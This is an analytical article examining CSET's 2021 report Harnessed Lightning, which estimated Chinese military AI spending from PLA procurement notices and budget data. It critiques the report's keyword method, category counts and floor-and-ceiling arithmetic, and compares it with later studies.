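# Harnessed Lightning: CSET's 2021 estimate of what China's military spends on AI

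## What the report set out to measure

*Harnessed Lightning* is a report on how China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), buy artificial intelligence (AI). The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University published it in October 2021. In it, Ryan Fedasiuk, Jennifer Melot and Ben Murphy estimated that the PLA spends between $1.6 billion and $2.7 billion a year on AI.

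Harnessed Lightning bases its lower figure on procurement notices, which military buyers publish when they look for a supplier or award a contract. In notices from eight months of 2020, it identifies 343 public equipment contracts that concerned AI or autonomy, 1.9 percent of all the public equipment contracts in its data. It assumes that AI took at least the same share of the PLA's equipment budget of about $86 billion, which gives a floor of $1.6 billion. The upper figure, or ceiling, comes from two other CSET researchers, who proposed it in 2019 as the most that China was likely to have spent on defence-related AI research in 2018.

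### What China publishes about its defence budget

China announces a defence budget every year, and the total for 2021 was $209 billion, second only to that of the United States. Saunders told the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission that the annual budget gives central and local government spending on defence but does not divide it by service or type of expenditure. In some years China has also reported spending in three broad categories, either to the United Nations or in a defence white paper: personnel, training and maintenance, and equipment. The equipment category combines research, procurement and maintenance costs, so it does not show spending on machine learning separately.

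The latest breakdown available to Fedasiuk and colleagues was for 2017, when equipment took 41 percent of China's military budget. *What Does China Really Spend on its Military?*, a page from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), now lists UN reports for 2020, 2021, 2022 and 2024, with equipment at 42.4 percent in 2024. None of these breakdowns shows AI spending separately. The official total also leaves out some military research and development and parts of the space programme, both of which are likely to include AI spending. The US Department of Defense estimated in 2025 that China's real military spending might be 32 to 63 percent above the announced budget.

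### Intelligentization and military-civil fusion

Chinese leaders describe the PLA's modernization in three stages. Mechanization, a priority from the 1980s, meant equipping troops with modern machines such as armoured carriers and infantry fighting vehicles. The PLA declared it "basically achieved" in 2020. Informatization, the main effort since the 1990s, means fighting with networks, sensors and data. The PLA aims to be fully mechanized and informatized by 2027. Intelligentization, the third stage, is built on AI and autonomous systems. The word first appeared in China's 2015 defence white paper, and one PLA writer expects this stage to end in wars of machines against humans or other machines.

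In practice the stages overlap. Fedasiuk and colleagues quote the analyst Dean Cheng, who observed that some units already had data links and a variety of drones while others were still replacing towed artillery with self-propelled guns. Such a force has much to buy besides AI, so a small AI share in its 2020 purchases is about what one would expect. Intelligentization has remained an ambition, though, and RAND (2026) describes it as a top priority of China's leader, Xi Jinping, that directly supports the PLA's goal of matching or surpassing the US military by mid-century.

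China's defence state-owned enterprises, the arms and aerospace companies that sell to the PLA and buy from smaller suppliers, have historically struggled to develop the technology for this stage. Military-civil fusion is the policy of also drawing on civilian firms and universities. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) traces it to 1978, when Deng Xiaoping encouraged military enterprises to make civilian goods. Hu Jintao introduced the present strategy in 2007, and Xi has made it a pillar of defence policy. Xi's government wants civilian technology to pass to the military and new firms to compete for contracts in an industry known for inefficiency. Officials now use the phrase less often in public, but McFaul and colleagues see no change in the aims.

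The policy also helps explain why outsiders have anything to count, since a military that wants offers from companies it has never dealt with has to tell them what it needs. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) found PLA requests "strikingly explicit" even about sensitive capabilities, and thought the PLA was probably trying to reach commercial vendors outside the traditional arms industry.

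### The $70 billion figure

The best-known number before 2021 was far larger than CSET's. Lieutenant General VeraLinn Jamieson, the US Air Force's deputy chief of staff for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, gave it at an Air Force Association breakfast in Washington on 26 July 2018. Oriana Pawlyk reported in *China Leaving US Behind on Artificial Intelligence* (2018) that Jamieson put "total spending on artificial intelligence systems in China" at $12 billion in 2017 and forecast at least $70 billion by 2020. That implies growth of about 80 percent a year.

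Jamieson's estimate most naturally reads as a total for the whole economy, including private companies. Jamieson did not say that the Chinese government, let alone the PLA, would spend this money. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the general had just mentioned China's ambition for a $150 billion domestic industry and offered the estimate to put that number into perspective. *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending* (Acharya and Arnold, 2019) notes that the method behind the estimate is not public, so nobody can check this reading against the calculation.

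Other writers then compared the figure with American government budgets. Dan Wood and Bradley Bowman of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, did so in a 2019 opinion article in The Hill, *America is in an AI fight for its life*. They contrasted the $70 billion with the roughly $4 billion that the Pentagon planned to invest in AI research and development in fiscal year 2020, and wrote of a US "investment shortfall". This compared a whole country's spending with a single department's research. They did not name Jamieson, and they introduced the forecast with a remark about how opaque Beijing's budget numbers are, so a reader would easily take it for state spending. MIT Technology Review described the same $70 billion as a number circulating in Washington for what the Chinese government was going to spend, and said it had fed fears of losing an AI arms race.

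A rough comparison would have raised doubts that the $70 billion was military spending. It is about four-fifths of the $86 billion that "Harnessed Lightning" attributes to all PLA equipment in 2021, including ships, aircraft and missiles.

Gregory Allen, writing for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2019), another Washington think tank, judged that China's national and local government spending on AI was "clearly in the tens of billions of dollars". He cited at least two regional governments that had each committed 100 billion yuan, or about $14.7 billion. But commitments are a poor guide to yearly spending. Acharya and Arnold looked at China's state-backed investment funds, which many observers count as AI spending, and judged from public reports that by late 2018 the funds had raised no more than a third of the money announced. Most such funds also spend their capital over up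 to ten years.

Acharya and Arnold made their own estimate from Chinese budget and grant data for 2018. They concluded that the government had probably spent a few billion dollars on AI research and development, civilian and military together, and at most closer to $10 billion. They thought tens of billions a year "highly unlikely". The military part of the estimate was the weakest because they had no data on how the PLA divided its research money among technologies. They assumed that AI took about the same share as in civilian research, and they attached "very low certainty" to the result. Their estimate also covered only research, not the PLA's purchases of AI.

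### Why the authors chose procurement notices

Fedasiuk and colleagues wanted to know what the PLA could already obtain. In their view, most analyses of military AI dealt more with what states hoped to do than with what they could do now, and the PLA made this worse by advertising its ambitions while keeping its technical capabilities secret. AI is also difficult to assess in general. When CSET launched the report, it quoted the US National Security Commission on AI, whose final report likened assessing the technology at one moment to trying "to catch lightning in a bottle".

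Harnessed Lightning uses contracts as evidence because a military that spends limited funds on a product evidently thinks it useful, whereas speeches and doctrinal articles show what officers would like to have. A contract also has a date and a buyer, and often a named supplier and a price. PLA notices contain very little about technical specifications or intended use, so the report also draws on PLA research papers, theoretical articles and suppliers' advertisements to infer what a purchase was probably for.

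Harnessed Lightning draws on 66,207 procurement notices published between 30 March and 1 December 2020, covering every step of the buying process. A unit sets out a need in a requirement, asks suppliers for prices in an inquiry, and invites formal offers in a bid solicitation. The 29,242 notices of these three types are evidence of gaps that the PLA wanted to fill. A contract award announces that a supplier has won an order. The supplier won against other bidders in 17,239 cases, and the buyer considered no other supplier in 3,847. The remaining notices changed or cancelled earlier ones or fitted none of these types.

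*Harnessed Lightning* bases its estimate on awards because an award is evidence that the PLA sought something and "ostensibly received" it. An award does not prove that the system arrived, worked, or reached a combat unit, but it is much stronger evidence of supply than a request. In two later CSET studies of AI-related notices from 2023 and 2024, Probasco and colleagues had more than 9,000 requests for proposals, while McFaul and colleagues had 2,857 awards. The award collection is missing some months, so this comparison is rough, but counting requests as purchases would overstate what the PLA buys.

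### What the PLA was buying

Fedasiuk and colleagues sorted the 343 AI-related contracts by use. They call the scheme imprecise, and many of the contract titles gave them little information.

| Use | Contracts | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent and autonomous vehicles | 121 | 35% | "Drone swarm targets" for the Ground Force, about $900,000 |
| Intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance | 63 | 18% | A system for processing text in several languages |
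| Predictive maintenance and logistics | 38 | 11% | Automatic test equipment for satellites |
| Information and electronic warfare | 29 | 8% | Software that groups public opinion on the internet |
| Simulation and training | 22 | 6% | A control-algorithm simulation for the Naval Aviation University |
| Command and control | 15 | 4% | A decision-making model for battalion and company commanders |
| Automated target recognition | 14 | 4% | Deep-learning detection of targets at sea |
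| Other (by subtraction) | 41 | 12% | Testing of an accelerator card for AI computing |

Vehicles are by far the largest category, with 121 contracts, and most of them are aircraft. Harnessed Lightning could not reliably distinguish self-steering aircraft from remotely controlled ones, so the 121 contracts are not a count of autonomous machines. Command and control has among the fewest contracts, although PLA strategists write about it constantly. Harnessed Lightning suggests that the most important projects of that kind are classified.

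*Harnessed Lightning* states in its conclusion that a plurality of the PLA's equipment contracts relate to information operations and control of the electromagnetic spectrum. But in the report's own count, which is the better guide, information and electronic warfare comes fourth, with 8 percent.

*Harnessed Lightning* draws two conclusions about the PLA's plans from the contracts and from Chinese military writing. The first is that the PLA hopes AI will erode the American advantage in undersea warfare. The Chinese navy has long been weak at finding submarines, and in 2017 it commissioned a network of acoustic sensors known as the "Underwater Great Wall". The 2020 purchases include seabed mapping, target recognition for undersea vehicles and, in five of the 343 contracts, autonomous underwater vehicles. Those five contracts would be weak evidence by themselves, and much of the case comes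 from published research and trials. In one 37-day trial, a Chinese underwater vehicle crossed 1,250 miles of the South China Sea. According to earlier CSET work cited in the report, such systems still had "a long way to go" because of the physics of sensing and communicating under water.

The other conclusion is that the PLA wants to jam and blind US sensor and communication networks. Chinese military writing clearly supports this. PLA theorists write of "systems destruction", which means winning by paralysing the enemy's networks instead of annihilating its forces, and a textbook from China's National University of Defense Technology describes US forces as extremely dependent on such networks. The contracts are less clear evidence. "Harnessed Lightning" lists seven electronic-warfare purchases as examples, but only one, for testing a "microwave reconnaissance jamming" drone, has jamming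 in its title. Others are for protective switches on optical-fibre lines and a terminal that collects environmental noise. There is stronger evidence for both conclusions in later work by Probasco and colleagues, who found numerous requests from 2023 and 2024 for technology to detect US naval forces on and under the sea and to counteract US space systems.

Harnessed Lightning also looked for signs of lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action, though states dispute the exact definition. It found PLA officers who objected to such weapons on moral and legal grounds, and military laboratories working on AI for target recognition and fire control, which these weapons would need. The paper acknowledges that target recognition alone does not make a weapon autonomous, and several of the 14 contracts in that category are with universities and institutes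 still at an early stage of the research.

Fedasiuk and colleagues judged that the PLA invests roughly as much in AI as the US military does. Yet their first key finding is that AI "so far represents a small fraction of overall purchasing activity". Only about 2% of the public equipment contracts they collected counted as AI, even though their definition covered most equipment that the buyer called "intelligent".

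## Finding the AI contracts among 66,207 notices

Fedasiuk and colleagues looked for AI only among the 21,086 contract awards for equipment, a category that included software and electronic components. Of these, 18,354 were public, for items ranging from toilet seats and ball bearings to finished CH-4 combat drones. A public award can list the buying unit, the intended user, the price and the winning supplier, while a confidential or secret one lists little more than a name.

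### From 18,354 contracts to 343

The authors searched the names of the public awards for 14 terms: 13 in Chinese and the English abbreviation "AI". Some terms are fairly specific to AI, such as "artificial intelligence", "computer vision" and "autonomous". Others are much broader, including "automatic", "unmanned", "robot", "prediction", "learning" and two Chinese words for "intelligent" or "smart". The authors started with explicit phrases and added the broader terms later to miss fewer contracts. In all, 523 names contained at least one term.

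Broad search terms also returned contracts unrelated to AI. "Learning" returned military education as well as machine-learning projects, and "automatic" returned manufacturing machinery. CSET read the names and descriptions of the 523 contracts and removed 180, about one in three. That left 343 AI-related contracts, 1.9 percent of the public awards.

Harnessed Lightning includes contracts for off-the-shelf drones, automatic weather monitoring and intelligent power distribution. It excludes those for moulds for making drones, wing parts, "intelligent welding systems" and "automatic drilling equipment". An appendix lists ten more decisions. For example, the authors counted a simulation system for cruise missiles and drones and a study for an "intelligent inspection system" for aerospace equipment, but not semi-automated blasting equipment or the automated subsystems of a 500-kilovolt test platform.

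*Harnessed Lightning* counts some contracts that are hard to distinguish from ones it excludes. It includes research on algorithms that estimate how deep a projectile has penetrated, based on the principles of seismic imaging, but excludes research on prediction methods for gas turbines. Either project might use machine learning or ordinary physics, and the titles do not show which. Including drones matters more, because many of them may be remotely piloted aircraft with little AI on board. There is precedent for a broad definition, since the Pentagon defines AI as the ability of machines to do tasks that normally require human intelligence, which is wide enough to include autopilots.

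Such choices could change the result much more than chance could. By a rough calculation, leaving out the 121 vehicle contracts would lower the count share (AI-related contracts as a percentage of all contracts) from 1.9 to 1.2 percent, while counting all 523 matches would raise it to 2.8 percent. The dollar floor would move in proportion. In a sample this large, random variation accounts for only about 0.2 percentage points either way.

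Any AI contracts that the search missed would raise the share. To look for them, the authors used Elicit, a research assistant that the lab Ought built on OpenAI's GPT-3. They gave it the 523 labelled contracts as examples, without the list of 14 terms, and had it review 1,000 rows of the original data. It picked out a few more contracts, but the authors judged that none concerned AI.

That is reassuring but not conclusive. Even if the 1,000 rows were a random sample of the awards and Elicit missed nothing in them, the true rate of missed contracts could be as high as 0.3 percent, which would add about 50 contracts and bring AI's share of the number of contracts to roughly 2.2 percent. Elicit's training examples also all contained one of the 14 terms, so it may have been poor at recognizing AI under other names.

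CSET's *Raw Data Used in the Production of Harnessed Lightning* contains the 343 notices, so anyone can question whether a notice should have been included. But they would also need the 180 rejected contracts and the rest of the public awards to recalculate the 1.9 percent.

*Harnessed Lightning* gives three different totals for public notices of every type: 49,493 in the text, 49,913 in a table and 45,868 in an appendix. Only 49,913 adds up to 66,207 with the confidential and secret notices. None of these totals affects the AI share, which is calculated using the number of public awards. The paper gives that number as 18,354, but the awards in the same table add up to 18,573. Using the higher number would lower the share from 1.87 to 1.85 percent, which makes no practical difference.

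### Sorting the contracts by use

Harnessed Lightning sorts the contracts into seven uses, the largest being vehicles, with 121 contracts, and intelligence and surveillance, with 63. These categories are more varied than their names suggest. Vehicles include at least four contracts for "intelligent satellites" that can adjust their orbits or approach other spacecraft, as well as the research on projectile penetration, which the authors filed under munitions. Intelligence and surveillance covers satellite image analysis, seabed mapping and the processing of foreign-language documents.

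Most of the command-and-control contracts had vague names such as "smart management systems". The few with enough detail to judge seemed designed to support human decisions rather than replace them. The authors based much of their account of this field on advertisements from companies such as DataExa and StarSee, which named the Chinese military as a client or partner. They could not confirm from procurement records that the military had bought every product.

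The authors also used Elicit to check their sorting. It labelled each contract after learning from their labels for some of the others. At first it agreed with the authors in 50 percent of cases. One author then reviewed the disagreements, changed some labels and ran Elicit again, and agreement rose to 62 percent. The authors kept their own labels where the two still differed. A comment from the ChinAI newsletter, which appears in CSET's *IBM Watson Leaves China in Defeat* (2021), described the initial disagreement as funny but cited the exercise as a sign of how hard the authors had tried to double-check their results.

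This exercise tested only how the contracts were sorted by use, not whether they concerned AI, so it doesn't support the 1.9 percent figure. The result was middling. Elicit agreed with the authors 62 percent of the time, compared with about 20 percent if it had assigned labels at random in the same proportions as theirs, but some of that agreement came from the authors changing their own labels after seeing Elicit's. Elicit used GPT-3, which was much weaker than today's models, so some of the disagreement was probably Elicit's mistake. Vehicles seem to be the largest category, but the order of the small categories, such as 15 contracts for command and control against 14 for target recognition, means very little.

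### Who placed the orders

The PLA's five service branches placed 3,726 of the 18,354 public orders. The other 14,628 came from defence state-owned enterprises, regional theatre commands, and military academies and research institutes.

| Buyer | Public contracts | AI-related contracts | Count share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic Support Force | 1,674 | 65 | 3.9% |
| Navy | 1,102 | 51 | 4.6% |
| Ground Force | 682 | 58 | 8.5% |
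| Air Force | 199 | 10 | 5.0% |
| Rocket Force | 69 | 4 | 5.8% |
| All five branches | 3,726 | 188 | 5.0% |
| All other buyers (by subtraction) | 14,628 | 155 | 1.1% |
| Total | 18,354 | 343 | 1.9% |

AI made up 5.0 percent of the service branches' orders, almost five times its share of everyone else's. The overall share was only 1.9 percent because the other buyers placed four times as many orders. The 5.0 percent figure is more relevant to what the armed forces themselves buy, and using it would raise the dollar floor considerably.

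Orders placed by state-owned companies are awkward to count as military purchases. The largest buyer of AI was the China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation (CASC), a state-owned maker of missiles and satellites, whose subsidiaries placed 82 of the 343 orders. If a company like this buys a sensor and then sells the PLA a satellite that carries it, counting both orders counts the sensor twice.

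The sample is also uneven across the service branches. Over eight months, it includes 1,674 equipment contracts from the Strategic Support Force, then the branch for space, cyber and information warfare, but only 199 from the Air Force and 69 from the Rocket Force. These counts can hardly reflect how much equipment each branch buys.

Secrecy removes more notices, since buyers marked 14,024 as confidential and 2,270 as secret, together a quarter of the total. About 12 percent of awards were classified, compared with 52 percent of requirements, the first step in a purchase. One possible reason for the difference is that many sensitive purchases never lead to any published award. The classified awards that do appear could not change the result much. If 10 percent of them were for AI, about five times the share among public awards, AI would account for about 2.8 percent of all awards by number.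 Contracts that are missing altogether create more uncertainty, and Fedasiuk and colleagues thought these probably included the PLA's biggest programmes.

Some of this follows from the purpose of public notices. According to IBTimes UK's *China launches military procurement website to make defence operations more transparent*, the PLA opened a website for weapons procurement partly to help private companies enter the defence market. IBTimes India's *China launches weapons procurement website* reports that Qin Zhen, an editor at the Beijing magazine *Ordnance Knowledge*, said the site covered weapons parts but no major platforms such as fighter jets and tanks. Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy do not name the sites their notices came from, which may be different, but their AI-related contracts are also small and include nothing that resembles a major weapons programme.

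### The suppliers

Of the 343 contracts, 331 named a supplier, and these went to 273 different suppliers. Most won a single contract and none won more than four. "Harnessed Lightning" classified the suppliers using company websites, job advertisements and ownership records. There were 166 private companies, about 67 subsidiaries of state-owned enterprises and 24 universities, and the rest were research institutes and others. Most of the private companies had fewer than 50 employees and less than $1 million in registered capital, the amount shareholders have committed to invest.

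Two claims about these suppliers go further than the data. Fedasiuk and colleagues write that 61 percent of the AI-related contracts went to the 166 private companies. But 166 is 61 percent of the 273 suppliers, and their own chart uses the number in that sense. The private companies' share of contracts could also be 61 percent, but a mistake seems more likely. CSET also lists as a key finding that most of the suppliers were private technology companies founded after 2010. It counted 108 private companies founded since 2010, which is a majority of the private suppliers but only 40 percent of all suppliers.

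Only 22 of the 273 suppliers, or 8 percent, were on US restriction lists. The authors checked the Commerce Department's Entity List, which limits exports, the Treasury's list of companies in which Americans may not invest, and the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. The 22 do not include suppliers whose parent company was listed. Including them raised the proportion to as much as 16.5 percent for a single list. That still left most suppliers free to buy American goods, and some resold them. Beijing Zhongtian Yonghua, which was on none of the lists, won an order in August 2020 to supply sensor equipment to CASC. A Chinese business directory describes it mainly as a distributor of American and Japanese instruments.

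### What later studies found

The 2021 finding that private companies were the main suppliers appears to conflict with later CSET work. McFaul and colleagues studied 2,857 awards from 2023 and 2024 and concluded that state-owned enterprises and research institutions with long-standing ties to the PLA still led in AI procurement.

Their selection was more elaborate than the one in 2021. They used a list of several hundred Chinese terms to find candidates, then judged each one both with further lists of terms that marked a title as AI or not AI and with an OpenAI language model, gpt-4.1-mini. A person decided when the two results differed. Their definition of AI was also broad. It included data collection and processing, and the terms that marked a title as AI included "software", "data" and "simulation". The 2,857 awards are therefore not comparable with the 343 from 2020, and the difference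 does not measure growth. Within the later data, awards rose 20 percent, from 1,039 in the last eight months of 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024.

At least 1,560 organizations won a contract. The authors credited each subsidiary's contracts to its parent, then studied the 338 organizations that won two or more. Of the fifteen with the most contracts, eleven were state-owned enterprises or research institutions linked to the defence sector. The China Electronics Technology Group Corporation, a state-owned electronics maker, won 90. But 243 of the 338 were what the authors call nontraditional vendors, companies that reported no state ownership. These companies won 764 contracts, more than either the state-owned enterprises or the research institutions.

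The two studies therefore conflict less than their headlines suggest. In both, private companies were the most numerous suppliers. Merging subsidiaries moved state-owned groups up the 2025 ranking, and leaving out suppliers with only one contract probably removed many small private firms. State-owned enterprises led most clearly in contract value. They won contracts worth $242.9 million, compared with $100.8 million for nontraditional vendors, and their average contract was more than four times as large. When contract sizes differ this much, a group's share of contracts can be very different from its share of spending.

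McFaul and colleagues report that the 2,090 awards with a stated price total $535.5 million. They use this total to describe their sample, not to estimate what the PLA spends on AI. They also don't say how many awards of all kinds the PLA published, so their data can't be used to update the 1.9 percent figure.

Probasco and colleagues studied requests from the same two years but chose not to count them by technique or military task. Some requests gave too little detail and others involved several tasks, so the researchers thought such counts could mislead. The same objection applies to the 2021 study's seven categories of use, because they were based on equally brief documents.

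Datenna's *Artificial Intelligence and the People's Liberation Army* (2025) draws on a commercial dataset of over 850,000 PLA procurement records since 2020. It counts 1,617 tenders under the Chinese words for "intelligent" and "smart", both of which were among CSET's 14 terms. That is about 0.2 percent of the records, a tenth of CSET's share. The two shares measure different things, since Datenna's records are not limited to equipment awards and its search used only two words. But the gap shows that the AI share of PLA procurement depends on which notices and words are counted.

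The right search terms also change over time. By 2025 PLA units were asking for systems built on particular commercial models. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick describe a request for a command system for groups of unmanned vehicles that would use a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and a military laboratory that wanted sixteen Nvidia H100 chips. A search for the 14 terms from 2020 could miss a notice whose title mentioned only a model or a chip.

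Checking such work from outside has become harder. Probasco and colleagues report that the requests they used are no longer accessible online, which is partly why they left out references to individual documents. Access to Chinese sources is also restricted more widely. MERICS, a German research institute on China, found that restrictions seemed to be growing fastest in technology policy, and California Insider reported on a study in which more than half of Chinese government websites could not be reached from abroad. Neither finding is specifically about military procurement. Some notices are still available, since McFaul and Bresnick were working in April 2026 with documents from that year.

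## Turning a share of contracts into $1.6 billion to $2.7 billion

Fedasiuk and colleagues turned their 1.9 percent into dollars with two multiplications. They assumed that equipment still took 41 percent of the official defence budget in 2021, as it had in 2017, and that AI took the same share of equipment spending as of public equipment contracts:

$209 billion × 41% ≈ $86 billion

$86 billion × 1.9% ≈ $1.6 billion

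The contracts date from 2020, so the inputs come from three different years. An endnote describes the result as spending in 2020, although the budget is for 2021. The budget had been growing by just over 6 percent a year, so using the 2020 budget would lower the $1.6 billion floor by only about $0.1 billion.

### How much money the contracts show

Of the 343 AI-related contracts, 205 included a price, and those prices totaled $49 million. They ranged from $1,300 for an alarm system to $3 million for a platform for managing drone data, and averaged about $240,000. If the other 138 contracts cost the same on average, all 343 were worth about $82 million, or about $120 million when scaled to a full year. The low end of the estimate, $1.6 billion, is about thirteen times that amount, so more than 90 percent of it is extrapolation.

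The endnote also gives the total as 3.5 billion yuan, which is ten times too high, probably because of a misplaced decimal point. At an average of 1.6 or 1.7 million yuan, 205 contracts come to about 350 million yuan, which matches the $49 million. The mistake does not affect the floor, because Harnessed Lightning calculated it from the number of contracts and not from their prices.

Judging by these prices, the public contracts cover only a small share of the PLA's spending. If all 18,354 had cost as much on average as the AI-related ones, they would have been worth about $6.6 billion a year, or 8 percent of the $86 billion spent on equipment. The true proportion could be higher or lower, but much of that money pays for ships, aircraft and missiles that do not appear in public notices. The $1.6 billion floor is right only if AI accounts for about the same share of that spending as it does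 of the public orders for ball bearings, software and small drones.

### Count share and value share

The 1.9 percent is a count share. A spending estimate needs the value share, which is AI-related contracts as a percentage of the money spent on contracts. The two are related by a simple formula:

value share = count share × (average AI-related contract ÷ average contract)

Fedasiuk and colleagues in effect assume that AI-related contracts are the same size, on average, as contracts in general. The low estimate of $1.6 billion would fall to $0.4 billion if AI-related contracts were on average a quarter as large, and rise to $3.2 billion if they were twice as large.

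"Harnessed Lightning" gives the average price of the AI-related contracts but not of all 18,354, so readers cannot compare the two even for the public contracts. Among those, AI contracts might well cost more than average, because many of the other orders were for cheap parts and supplies. Across the whole equipment budget, they could cost far less than average, since a typical AI order of $240,000 is tiny beside the price of a warship. But the paper also counts complete drones as AI, and a secret programme to build combat drones could cost more than everything in the sample, so the estimate could be either too high or too low.

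The choice of contracts also affects the estimate. The table compares the low end of the published estimate with rough calculations that each change one input and keep equipment spending at $86 billion.

| Assumption | AI share | Spending per year |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 1.9% | $1.6 billion |
| AI-related contracts a quarter of the average size | 0.5% | $0.4 billion |
| AI-related contracts twice the average size | 3.7% | $3.2 billion |
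| All 523 keyword matches count as AI | 2.8% | $2.5 billion |
| No vehicle contracts count as AI | 1.2% | $1.0 billion |
| Share among the five service branches only | 5.0% | $4.3 billion |

The last row matches the budget more closely, because equipment spending is the PLA's own money, while state-owned companies pay for the parts they order. But few of the service branches' contracts came from the Air Force and the Rocket Force, which buy some of the most expensive equipment. The $4.3 billion estimate depends on the same assumption about prices and is no more reliable than the published figure.

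Changing two inputs together widens the range much further. Leaving out vehicles and assuming AI-related contracts are small gives less than $0.3 billion, while using the service branches' share and assuming large contracts gives $8.7 billion. Both extremes seem unlikely, but even with the published 1.9 percent share, the estimate falls below $1 billion if AI-related contracts are less than about three-fifths of the average size.

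### Why the authors call it a floor

Fedasiuk and colleagues call $1.6 billion a floor because they think that the most expensive AI projects are probably classified, and that more of the money for such a new technology goes to research than to finished products.

Secrecy alone does not make the estimate too low, because Harnessed Lightning applies its 1.9 percent to the whole equipment budget, which includes secret purchases. Secret AI projects would raise the total only if AI made up more than 1.9 percent of the PLA's secret spending, which also covers many missiles, submarines and aircraft. A higher share is quite possible. If 10 percent of the classified awards in the data were for AI, the low end of the estimate would rise to about $2.4 billion.

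A single large programme could also change the estimate. Harnessed Lightning notes that the United States classes a weapons programme as major when it expects to spend more than $2.79 billion on procurement over the programme's life. One Chinese AI programme of that size, spread over ten years, would cost about $280 million a year, more than twice the annual value of all the AI-related contracts in the public data.

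The argument about research is partly right. China's equipment category includes research, and Fedasiuk and colleagues compare it with American spending on procurement and research combined. The $86 billion therefore already includes research that the defence budget pays for, although AI may well account for more than 1.9 percent of that research spending. But the official budget leaves out some military research, and the floor leaves it out too.

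Both arguments make a figure above $1.6 billion plausible, but a narrower definition of AI or a low price ratio could outweigh them, so $1.6 billion is not a guaranteed minimum. In its main text, *Harnessed Lightning* presents the estimate as holding "if public contracts reflect how the PLA prioritizes different emerging technologies". The executive summary omits this condition and says only that the PLA probably spends more than $1.6 billion. The contracts document only $49 million over eight months.

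### The ceiling

The upper figure comes from Acharya and Arnold, who estimated the Chinese government's 2018 spending on AI research. China does not publish its military research budget, so they looked for money that the finance ministry had not explained. The ministry reported 832.7 billion yuan in science and technology spending that year, but the items it listed added up to only 523.9 billion. That left 308.8 billion yuan, or about $45 billion, unexplained.

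Earlier work by the researchers Yutao Sun and Cong Cao had treated similar unexplained spending in 2011 as military, and had estimated that just under 60 percent of it went to research and development. Acharya and Arnold used both ideas. They then assumed that AI took between 1 and 10 percent of military research, as it seemed to in civilian programmes. The upper end gives the ceiling:

308.8 billion yuan × 60% × 10% ≈ 19 billion yuan, or $2.7 billion

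With AI at 1 percent, the result is about $300 million. The true amount could be even lower, because this estimate still counts all the unexplained money as military, which Acharya and Arnold thought highly unlikely. They attached "very low certainty" to the whole range. They also asked readers not to cite the component figures on their own, because they had calculated them only to reach a rough total for civilian and military research together. Fedasiuk and colleagues cited the military component on its own, but kept the warning that the true amount was "possibly much less".

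The weakest input is the 308.8 billion yuan of unexplained spending. Sun and Cao had studied only central government spending, and Acharya and Arnold write in an endnote that just 88 billion yuan of the unexplained amount was central. They give the local part as 300 billion, but that would bring the total to 388 billion, so it should be about 221 billion. If only the central money was military, the upper estimate falls to about $0.8 billion.

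Acharya and Arnold included local money because they doubted that China's military science spending had shrunk, and the 88 billion yuan they got without it was less than the roughly 105 billion that Sun and Cao had found for 2011. But including all of it means that military research spending tripled in seven years, growing by 17 percent a year. They also calculated that if this spending had grown only as fast as China's public research spending in general, it would have been about 140 billion yuan in 2018 instead of 185 billion. That would lower the ceiling to about $2.0 billion.

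The 10 percent figure is also uncertain, and it too comes from counting projects. Acharya and Arnold looked at 594 sub-projects in the funding calls of China's National Key R&D Programs, which pay for applied research. They counted 22 as AI under a strict standard and 85 under a generous one that accepted words such as "smart", "robot" and "autonomous", much like the 2021 search terms. The calls did not state the budget of each sub-project, so they divided each programme's money equally among its sub-projects and estimated that AI received between 3 and 13 percent of the funds. They rounded the upper figure down to 10 because many of the projects seemed to be mostly about hardware. At 13 percent, the upper estimate of spending would have been about $3.5 billion.

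A review from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government, produced much lower figures for civilian research than CSET's. In *A Brief Examination of Chinese Government Expenditures on Artificial Intelligence R&D*, Colvin, Liu and colleagues (2020) examined four funding programmes that CSET had also covered. They excluded one, the state-backed investment funds, from their total because its spending was not comparable with US government research spending. In the other three, they found $138 million of AI research in 2018, compared with CSET's $211 million to $452 million. They put AI's share of the National Key R&D Programs at 0.7 percent, compared with CSET's 3 to 13 percent.

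Most of this difference comes from the definition of AI. Colvin and colleagues used the US government's definition for its own civilian research budget, which counts a project as AI only if it does not fit better in another category, such as robotics or large-scale data analysis. They described their figure of $138 million as a lower bound, since robotics projects may include some AI research. If AI also made up 0.7 percent of military research, the upper estimate of $2.7 billion would fall to about $190 million. The definition alone can evidently change the result more than tenfold, though the $190 million is not an estimate of military spending, which their review excluded.

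Colvin and colleagues also doubted that anyone could make a credible national estimate, even for civilian research. The two programmes with full public data accounted for only about 10 percent of China's civilian research spending, and analysts had chosen them partly because they were known to fund AI. Applying their AI share to the rest could therefore overstate the total. This objection is stronger for military research, for which there were no project data.

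### Two different quantities

The two ends of the $1.6 billion to $2.7 billion range measure different things. The $1.6 billion is an estimate of what the PLA spends on AI equipment, based on contracts from 2020 and a budget from 2021. The $2.7 billion is the most that Acharya and Arnold thought China was likely to have spent on military AI research in 2018.

The money also comes from different accounts. Acharya and Arnold started from the science section of the finance ministry's accounts, while Fedasiuk and colleagues started from the defence budget. China publishes too little to show how far the two overlap. If they do not overlap at all, it would make more sense to add the estimates. $1.6 billion for equipment plus $0.3 billion to $2.7 billion for research would give a total of $1.9 billion to $4.3 billion.

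The 2018 ceiling also doesn't apply to later years. Acharya and Arnold found that AI-related grants from China's main funder of basic research roughly doubled between 2014 and 2018. If military AI research kept growing at that pace, the ceiling would have risen from $2.7 billion in 2018 to $3.8 billion by 2020. Fedasiuk and colleagues also describe the spending more loosely as "in the low billions of U.S. dollars", which the evidence supports better than it does the range.

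### Which defence budget to use

The floor depends on China's official defence budget, which is well below outside estimates of China's military spending. CSIS gives the official budget for 2025 as about $246.5 billion. SIPRI (2026), a Stockholm institute that tracks military spending, estimates that year's total at $336 billion, and CSIS cites a similar estimate of $341 billion from the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London.

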